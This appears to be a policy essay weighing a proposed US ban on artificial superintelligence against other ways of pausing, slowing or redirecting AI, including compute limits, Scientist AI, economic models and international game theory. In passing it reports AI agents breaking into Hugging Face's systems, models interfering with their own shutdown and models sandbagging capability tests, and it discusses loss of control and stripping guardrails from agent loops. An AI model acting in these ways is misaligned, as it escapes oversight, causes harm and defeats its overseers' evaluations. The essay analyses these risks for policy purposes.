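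The pause could make some models more dangerous. After a model is released, outsiders find ways around its safeguards, and the developer often responds by training it to refuse the new kind of request. Neither the sponsors' summaries nor The Standard's account mentions an exemption for such repairs. Without one, a company that found its model explaining how to make a nerve agent could put a filter around the model or withdraw it, but retraining it would be illegal. The new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause covers the period before the department is ready.

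The sponsors could add an exemption for changes that only reduce a danger. It would be hard to enforce, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably can also make it better at following other instructions, and companies would be tempted to present upgrades as safety fixes. An exemption for emergencies, with a record of every change for the department to review later, would limit that temptation.

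The ban on fine-tuning would also affect people far from frontier AI development. According to Tom's Guide, individuals with no connection to an AI company could go to prison for reckless violations. That would be harsh for a student who downloads the largest Llama 3.1 model and spends a few hundred dollars adapting it to medical notes, which modifies a covered system but adds almost nothing to its abilities.

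#### How long the pause would last

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This might take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

This condition gives politicians unusual incentives. A president who wanted AI companies to resume work would have to quickly build an agency that regulates them, and senators who liked the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm the secretary. "Fully staffed" is also a demanding standard because large agencies nearly always have vacancies, and a court might have to decide how many the law allows.

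#### The department and the penalties

After the pause, the bill would become a licensing system. Tom's Guide reports that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute covered models, and approval before deploying them. The department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. In the long run, the bill would therefore put conditions on developing models short of superintelligence, and these would be much stricter than any in the FRONTIER Act. They would also overturn current policy, because a Trump executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard.

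People who recklessly violate certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their assets and intellectual property. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

These penalties avoid two weaknesses of existing law. Prison and dissolution work even if the company could never pay for the damage, and recklessness is easier to prove than the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. But the penalties suit the pause better than the ban. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will use, though it may not know whether the result will be a superintelligence. To enforce the ban, prosecutors would therefore have to prove that the developer consciously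 ignored that possibility. If the system had escaped human control, the trial would also come too late to prevent the escape.

### Whether current models could count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar used a broad definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the announcement, and a stricter one in the release they issued when they introduced the bill, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The table compares both with the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), with details from a summary by Congress Docket.

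| Version | Comparison with humans | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, on announcement | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could after easy modification | *Or* can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment |
| Sanders–Casar, on introduction | Exceeds them across most domains | *Or* can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Matches or exceeds them across most domains or tasks | *And* can operate autonomously for long periods, *and* might modify itself to escape control |

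A current model could plausibly meet the first version. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Brockman meant AGI in that sense, Astra would come close to meeting the narrower version too. However, he had a commercial interest in promoting the model, and he may have meant something looser.

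The definitions don't specify which humans to compare the system with. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. A later analysis put it nearer the top third. Either way, it beat most of the candidates and would have beaten almost anyone who had never studied law. Models have been ahead of the average adult in many exam-like subjects for years, but a system would have to do far more to meet a definition that compared it with the best specialist in each field.

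"Most domains" is just as open to interpretation. A regulator who lists 50 school and university subjects will classify a system as superintelligent sooner than one who lists jobs such as running a restaurant or negotiating a ceasefire. Developers could also train a model to do badly on whichever tests the department chose, and a capable model might do so without being trained to.

The second test, about disempowering humanity, is closer to the danger the sponsors fear. In an interview quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI too powerful for humans to control or turn off. Nobody can directly test whether an AI is that powerful without taking the risk, so the department would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

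The bill's list of dangerous capabilities might serve that purpose, but today's models already show several of them. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, models in Palisade's experiments interfered with their own shutdown, and Amodei says AI is starting to help build its successors. MeriTalk describes systems with such capabilities as prohibited outright. The sponsors' summaries describe a milder rule, under which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction only of superintelligence. Under that reading, the maker of a current model would have to remove those capabilities rather than destroy the model. AI companies would certainly litigate the difference, which is worth billions of dollars to them.

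### Other proposals to stop

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence specifies no threshold, agency or penalty, and its prohibition would end once its conditions were met. One of those conditions, a scientific consensus on safety, looks distant, given how widely researchers disagree about the risk. The Sanders–Casar ban is permanent and has no such conditions, although Congress could repeal it. The Statement's vagueness helped it attract signatures, but a supporter of it could reasonably oppose the Sanders–Casar bill.

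Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more detailed plan in November 2025. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. This goes much further than limiting computing power, because it would forbid some mathematics and some published papers. The treaty includes this restriction because developers would otherwise learn to do more with the computation they were allowed, which is the same trend that weakens the 10²⁵ threshold. Existing AI applications would remain available.

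Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would restrict ownership of the chips themselves. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s, running at 40% of their peak, perform about 10²³ operations a year, so they would need a century to reach the Sanders–Casar threshold. The limit is so low because Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how much computation superintelligence will require once methods improve, and that humanity will not get a second attempt. A reader who doubts either claim has little reason to accept a limit that would affect many university laboratories.

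Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, about twice what Epoch estimates for Grok 3, and the computing power used to run a system at 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak of 100,000 H100s. His main concern is the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AI with one or two of these properties could continue under lighter rules, while developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, including personal liability for executives.

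The limits cover a thousandfold range. The costs below use the same chip prices as before.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Cost of that run | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | When development can proceed without the risks it is meant to prevent |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Just under 10²⁵ | $14 million | When the department has its staff and rules |
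| 2023 open letter | About 2 × 10²⁵, if GPT-4's size is the limit | $28 million | After at least six months |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | No fixed date |

Every proposal except Aguirre's would prohibit training runs that leading developers carried out years ago, so those proposals are clearly reversals. Aguirre's cap would have allowed every model in the earlier table, but it would become a reversal as developers outgrew it. His rules on autonomy would affect developers sooner.

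In March 2026, Sanders introduced a different kind of pause, a moratorium on building data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The sponsors' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) cites the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence in support, but neither asked for a halt to construction. Companies could also still train larger models in existing data centres. A company that already has 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Over several years, the moratorium would slow growth in computing power for hospitals' and film studios' data as well as for frontier AI.

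### Slowing down without stopping

The heads of the leading companies have mostly offered to slow down if others do too, but if every company sets that condition, none of them has to act. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects their statements. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

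The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay ask for a slower pace rather than a halt. The essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Outside evaluators make development easier to inspect but do not slow it. Coordination between companies would slow it, but raises problems under antitrust law.

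Any agreement on pace has to specify what the companies would slow. Epoch has estimated that the computation used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Suppose that it grows 4.5-fold and that better methods make each operation three times as useful every year. The best models' *effective* computation, which counts both, then grows 13.5-fold a year. The time it takes to multiply by 100 is

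ln 100 ÷ ln 13.5 ≈ 1.8 years.

If companies agreed to let training runs no more than double in size each year, reaching a given level of ability would take 2.6 years. If they froze training runs at today's size and kept improving their methods at the same rate, it would take 4.2 years. So even a complete freeze on scale might delay it by only two or three years. The freeze would probably slow research as well, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI that does AI research could speed it up.

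An agreement to delay only public releases would achieve less, since the companies could keep using their newest models internally. If nobody learned to control advanced systems during a two-year slowdown, the same risk would arrive two years later. Advocates of a pause face the same objection, and some answer it by proposing a different kind of AI to work on.

### Narrow tools

The most familiar alternative is AI built for one kind of problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and the work won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Epoch estimates that its training took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips and beat the leading European forecasting system on 90% of 1,380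 measures.

In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, who heads the think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. The results above show that some of that progress doesn't need a frontier model. But both successes came in fields with decades of carefully collected data and a clear measure of a correct answer, and most office work has neither. A company that wanted narrow tools for contracts, payroll and customer complaints would have to build or buy each one separately, and would lose the convenience of a single assistant for all three.

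Limiting AI to narrow tools would do a lot to prevent loss of control, since a protein model does not make plans or understand that it could be shut down. It would do much less to prevent misuse. In 2022, researchers at a small drug-discovery company took a model designed to avoid toxic molecules and reversed it to generate them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

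Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the specialised genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Sanders and Casar cite this as one reason for their bill. By the formula above, training the largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the pause would not have covered it. MIRI's treaty would have covered it unless the model received an exemption. Casar says the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, but that clause would do little about models like Evo 2 unless it applied to models under the threshold.

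A move to narrow tools would redirect science as a whole, but it would reverse development at companies whose main product is a general model, because they would have to abandon the generality that their customers pay for.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a system that could be as general as today's models but would not act. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them. It would have no goals in the world and no memory of its own projects to protect.

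The simplest use is research, where people would put questions to the system and carry out the experiments themselves. It could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. To make the estimate, it would average over its theories:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true).

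Suppose an AI agent proposes a chemistry experiment. Under one theory, which has a 95% probability of being right, the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 5% probability, it is 20%. The weighted average is about 1.1%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would allow the experiment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other researchers consider a more cautious rule, based on the worst theory that is still plausible. That rule would stop the experiment because of the 20% risk, but it would also stop many harmless experiments.

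There is little evidence yet that this works at scale. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the earlier one tested its guardrails in a small simulated gambling problem. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an ordinary model, gives the idea some indirect support. After the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, its confidence in its answers to test questions closely matched how often it was right. Later training to make it a more helpful assistant weakened that match. This fits Bengio's worry that training a model to please people makes it a less honest predictor, but good calibration on test questions doesn't show that a model can estimate the consequences of an experiment nobody has done.

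Money is another constraint. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to build Scientist AI, started with about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of a training run at 10²⁶ operations.

Scientist AI would keep the scale and generality of present AI development but drop the autonomy that companies are now trying to sell, so it would redirect development more than reverse it. It might still be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill. If it worked as well as Bengio hopes, it would exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and the bill's definition does not require autonomy. Training it would probably also take more than 10²⁵ operations. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would not cover it, because that definition also requires long-term autonomy. Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so legislators who rely on his warnings might want to check whether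 their definition outlaws his alternative.

### Turning an answering machine into an agent

Critics of non-agentic AI argue that somebody will quickly turn it into an agent. A short program prompts the system for the action most likely to achieve a user's goal, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a developer published Auto-GPT, which did this with a model built to answer one message at a time. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but AI companies have since built far better agents.

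The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a business that uses AI agents will tend to beat one that only asks AI for advice, because an agent can act faster than a person who has to approve each step and can learn by choosing its own experiments. This competition is also how gradual displacement begins. Even a perfectly honest AI adviser could end up making the decisions if its users stopped checking its answers.

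Bengio and his colleagues don't claim that their design removes this danger. They would use Scientist AI to supervise agents, and eventually to study whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. Scientist AI's operator could also refuse questions that look like steps in a harmful plan. These protections work only while a responsible organisation runs the system, because anyone who steals the model or obtains published weights can write the loop and leave out the guardrail.

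A law that favoured non-agentic AI would therefore have to restrict what people connect to a model as well as how developers train it. The connecting program may be only a few dozen lines long, so inspectors could not find every copy. Large deployments are easier to detect. The break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and running that many on a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, which somebody has to supply and bill for. Aguirre's cap on the power used to run a system relies on the same fact, but it is far too high to catch an operation of that size. To prevent another such break-in, a regulator would need the companies that rent out chips and models to report large groups of agents, as banks report large cash deposits.

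## Weighing what slowing or redirecting AI would cost

Slowing AI would delay economic growth and medical progress, and a badly designed rule could make AI more dangerous. John McGinnis thought the case against regulating AI as an existential threat was overwhelming when he wrote *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), which appeared four months before ChatGPT.

### McGinnis's case against regulation

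McGinnis's argument has four premises:

1. Regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so their rules would hold back useful work.
2. The danger is neither imminent nor probable, which makes dangerous research even harder to identify.
3. National rules might strengthen rogue states, and countries could not verify that others were obeying an international ban.
4. Governments would do better to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, because this would build up knowledge of the dangers.

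OpenAI misjudged its own models in July 2026, and an outside official would probably have done no better, which supports the claim about regulators' ignorance. The claim counts most against MIRI's draft treaty, which would require officials to decide which research to forbid. It matters less for audits, incident reports and compute thresholds, which apply to a few very large training runs regardless of what the researchers hope to discover. Officials also have better evidence than in 2022, because several developers now test whether finished models can help with weapons or hacking. But those tests can't show which research will produce a dangerous model in five years.

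The claim that the danger is not imminent has looked weaker since the Hugging Face break-in and the first reports of recursive self-improvement. The 10% median in the latest AI Impacts survey can still fairly be called "not probable", but governments regulate many improbable dangers. An article in Lawfare notes that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks, although it accepts that AI is more uncertain. *Radical Optionality* warns that early rules may stifle innovation or lock in mistakes, while late ones may achieve nothing. It recommends that governments build their capacity to govern AI now, which should help whatever the evidence eventually shows.

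McGinnis's first objection also applies to his own remedy. To subsidise only harmless AI, officials must decide which AI is harmless, which he says they can't do. Their mistakes would at least waste only some money, whereas a mistaken ban can stop a whole field. A subsidy also doesn't restrain a company that prefers to build something else.

### What a delay costs in output and lives

A rule can succeed against a specific harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation, as Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, points out. The size of that loss depends on how much growth AI would bring. McKinsey researchers forecast in 2023 that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth until 2040. If a rule delayed the whole of that gain by two years, roughly what a freeze on the size of training runs might do, output would be lower each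 year by

2 × 0.6% = 1.2%, or about $360 billion,

at the bottom of the range, and by about 7%, or $2.1 trillion, at the top. These figures are probably too high for a rule that affects only new frontier models, because businesses would go on adopting the existing ones. The loss would also be temporary if the gain lasted equally long whenever it started.

Delay may also mean that people die whom AI could have saved. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic. If AI would end death, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted that figure for anyone mainly concerned with present people. He guessed that a year's pause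 around the arrival of artificial general intelligence would improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, found an effect that large hard to believe.

The 0.7% is an upper limit, because no AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. If it prevented a tenth of deaths in its first year, the pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.07 percentage points.

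### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. He supposes that the AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For Americans that multiple is about 6, because economists put a year of life at roughly $250,000 and Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000. The expected loss is therefore 6% a year, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer they value their lives more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

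How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so a very large gain in wealth can justify a very large risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows. On Jones's figures, even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than the average American's is now, so someone with these preferences would refuse it if the chance of extinction were above one in seven.

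The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2%, the expected loss is 12% a year, and society should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. He also points out that people with low incomes gain more from growth and would accept more risk, so a rule that suits rich countries may not suit poor ones.

The cautious results change if AI also lengthens lives. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones finds that large cuts in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable. Medical progress is therefore a better argument for fast development than general prosperity.

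The basic model in Jones's *"The AI Dilemma"* also allows only two choices at any moment, to continue or to stop for good, while most proposals would postpone AI. A forum post extending his work tries to add pauses. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause is worthwhile under certain assumptions.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks what people should pay to make it safer. That makes it more relevant to McGinnis's subsidies than to a pause. At the best level of spending,

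safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. Jones starts with values he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption. They give 1.8%.

His fuller calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove up to half of that risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $4.7 trillion, every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during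 Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's other figures. He values a life at $10 million, so cutting everyone's risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both used the same units, 15.8% would be the right answer for a 10% risk over the decade, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. For a 1% risk, it would be zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The average from the simulations is presumably too high for the same reason.

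Safety research may still be worth the money at a 1% risk. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the thousandth billion, but in a small field the first billion would probably do far more. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right amount was.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove disastrous

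In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the choice is how quickly to use a new technology across the economy. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back. An industry should therefore adopt the new technology only when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × resulting loss.

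In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive, so the yearly chance starts at 1%. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. The chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first.

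Acemoglu and Lensman find that the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because, in their model, it also does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms would adopt it too quickly, since they bear only part of that damage.

In the model, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI later only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. Otherwise, it is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting. If they learn mainly from using AI, a long delay teaches them little, and the authors suggest trying it in a few industries first. Growth also has to stay below the interest rate, set at 4% in the example, so the model can't be applied to the 10% growth that Jones considers.

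The paper's policy advice is closer to Andrew Ng's position than to a compute threshold. Its ideal rule is a tax that differs by industry. Its simpler alternative is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the technology has a good record. Neither rule would apply to an accident inside an AI company before any industry has adopted the model.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the cost of slowing the developer itself. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe over 18 months. A company instead spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path while still using its spare capacity for safety. Even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes, the risk falls to 8%. The company's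 customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value its services would have given them over five years.

If safety research is as productive as assumed, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, at a cost of 4.1%. If it is less than 57% as productive, no rule can keep the risk under the scenario's monthly limit without delaying development by more than a year. Gan stresses that his inputs are other people's judgements, and 75% is far above most estimates. His results are most useful for showing how much a pause's value depends on what researchers achieve during it.

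### What Europe's privacy law cost

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is one of the best-studied examples of regulating technology in advance. It requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data, keep records and assess risky uses before they begin.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in European and American technology firms before and after the law. An early version of their study found that the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the size of the average deal by about 40%. Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

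The law also helped large companies for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in the week after enforcement began. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

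These studies measured what the law cost but not the value of the privacy it protected. Some of the investment Europe lost may also have gone to American firms, which would be a loss for Europe but not for the world.

The comparison with frontier AI is loose, mainly because the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including hobbyists with a single app, while the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would cover about five companies. The essay *ai 2027* warns of a costly compliance industry and cites a researcher named Rinehart, who estimates that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. That is about seven months' work for one person. At $200 an hour, it would cost $228,000, less than 0.2% of the $140 million needed for a training run at 10²⁶ operations. A small firm would notice that expense, but the rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024,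 was for developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters.

The finding about apps may be more relevant to AI. Nobody knows which new app will succeed, so a law that halves the number of attempts probably prevents some successes that nobody will hear about. A pause on new models would have the same hidden effect. But the GDPR only put conditions on what firms did, so it is weak evidence of the harm an outright ban would do.

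Other comparisons rest on less evidence. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* attributes half a century of delays to American energy projects to environmental review, and the growth of the internet to light regulation in the 1990s. Both claims are plausible, but the internet had many other advantages, and it did not prompt warnings at the time that people could lose control of the technology, as AI does now.

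### How safety rules could make AI less safe

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through four short invented stories. In one, a safety researcher wants to investigate some worrying capabilities of a new model, but her manager orders her to work on an outdated government test instead, because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos. In another, an agency approves huge training runs for defence contractors and leading AI companies but rejects a harmless experiment on how models work internally, because its forms suit the organisations it already knows.

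Stories are not evidence, but these describe a familiar problem, which the post compares to the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. The problem would be worst under a licensing law with fixed tests, which would be out of date soon after officials wrote them. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would write their own safety plans, which avoids outdated tests but allows weak ones. A company can also hire other people to deal with regulators, although few understand frontier models well enough to do the technical part.

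In a third scenario, a law forbids large training runs without a licence, models that anyone can download disappear, and everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies. Rules would be only part of the reason for this concentration, because a newcomer at the frontier already needs hundreds of millions of dollars for chips. Exempting small developers would reduce the risk, but a threshold that counts only computation wouldn't exempt a university or nonprofit that publishes large models and earns nothing from them.

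### Industry influence over the regulator

A regulator that deals with a single industry depends on it for information and often for staff, and may come to serve that industry's interests. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. In the discussion of Tabarrok's article, Kokotajlo said he had thought capture was the most likely outcome of AI regulation and had wondered whether his own work on regulation was helping. He still supports some rules because he thinks AI would be more dangerous without them.

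Kokotajlo favors rules that are hard to capture. He would first require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could develop artificial general intelligence in secret. He also thinks a pause is harder for companies to manipulate than detailed tests, although he worries about a selective pause that exempts the largest companies. This makes the choice of rules difficult, because those that do the least damage to innovation may also be the easiest for companies to shape.

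Richard Ngo, another commenter, worries more about the government. He thinks rules strong enough to satisfy people who consider doom very likely could lead to totalitarianism, or put AI under officials who are worse than companies at making it safe. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote the article, argues that firms often take a longer view than politicians. A retiring farmer, for example, won't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But this incentive works only if buyers can see the damage, and an AI company's share price barely reflects the risk of a disaster that would leave no buyers.

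AI companies' support for regulation makes some people suspicious. According to an article published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Sam Altman has defended the industry against its critics while advocating oversight of the most powerful AI tools. A large company may well want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. OpenAI has also been selective about which rules it supports. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 and said that such rules should come from the federal government.

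A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in 1986. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is now recovering. It is better to judge an AI rule by whether it would reduce the danger regardless of who supports it, and whether it restricts its supporters as much as their rivals.

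### An antitrust exemption for companies that slow down

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's proposal that companies coordinate their pace. The Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back better models, they would be acting much like a cartel, because customers would wait longer for improvements while the companies kept selling the old models. Khan says Amodei therefore wants the government to grant an exemption.

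Teachout objects that this would let AI companies police themselves. Meta began its own oversight initiatives around 2018, and in her view they were mostly a way to keep the government out. She writes that jury trials have since revealed that Meta was hiding evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She is also suspicious of companies that seek such an exemption.

Their concern has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies allowed to discuss what to hold back could likewise agree to postpone expensive safeguards along with dangerous capabilities.

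Supporters of coordination can reply that an exemption need not be so broad. The Defense Production Act already protects companies that join certain agreements under government supervision, and makers and distributors of medical supplies used that protection during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI agreement could follow that model, with officials at every meeting, a published text, a ban on discussing prices and an expiry date. Without such protection, a company that agreed with its rivals to slow down would risk being sued, even if its motives were sincere.

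Congress could also limit AI training itself. Companies that each obey a legal limit don't have to agree with one another, so they need no antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue, so a reliable new exemption would probably need an act of Congress too. The practical argument for an exemption is that legislators may find it easier to let the companies choose a limit than to agree on one themselves.

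## Checking whether a rule would hold across borders

An act of Congress can stop American companies from racing one another, but Chinese companies would be free to carry on. The United States might then give up its lead without making the world much safer. The problem is worse if, as McGinnis suspects, no one could verify an international ban. How serious it is depends on what each country would gain by racing alone and whether its rival would find out in time.

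### A pause as a game between two states

Suppose, for illustration, the United States and China each decide whether to restrain frontier development or race, and each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, so each expects to lose 10 points. If only one races, the chance is 6%. The racer also gains points from its lead, and its rival loses the same number. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything. The table gives the American payoffs, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

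| Value of the lead | Both restrain | Only China races | Only the US races | Both race | Best choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −8 | −4 | −10 | Restrain, whatever China does |
| 5 | 0 | −11 | −1 | −10 | Do the same as China |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 3 | −10 | Race, whatever China does |

In every row, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race. When the lead is worth little, a national pause helps even if China ignores it, because the fall in risk is worth more than the lead. But when the lead is worth 9 points, pausing alone leaves the United States worse off than racing. In the middle row, each country will hold back if it trusts the other to do so.

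Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as in the last row. It measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always looks like a loss. Some governments may think this way, but the measure leaves out the risk of catastrophe, which is the reason for pausing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that the middle row is the better model.

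*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both views. In its model, the temptation to race is greatest when the two countries are level, and it weakens when neither is sure that superintelligence is possible. In another case, the leader would rather pause but the country behind sees a chance to overtake. That may be close to the present position. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One of the paper's co-authors is Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a prohibition, but the paper concludes that states will pause only if they think losing control would be bad enough.

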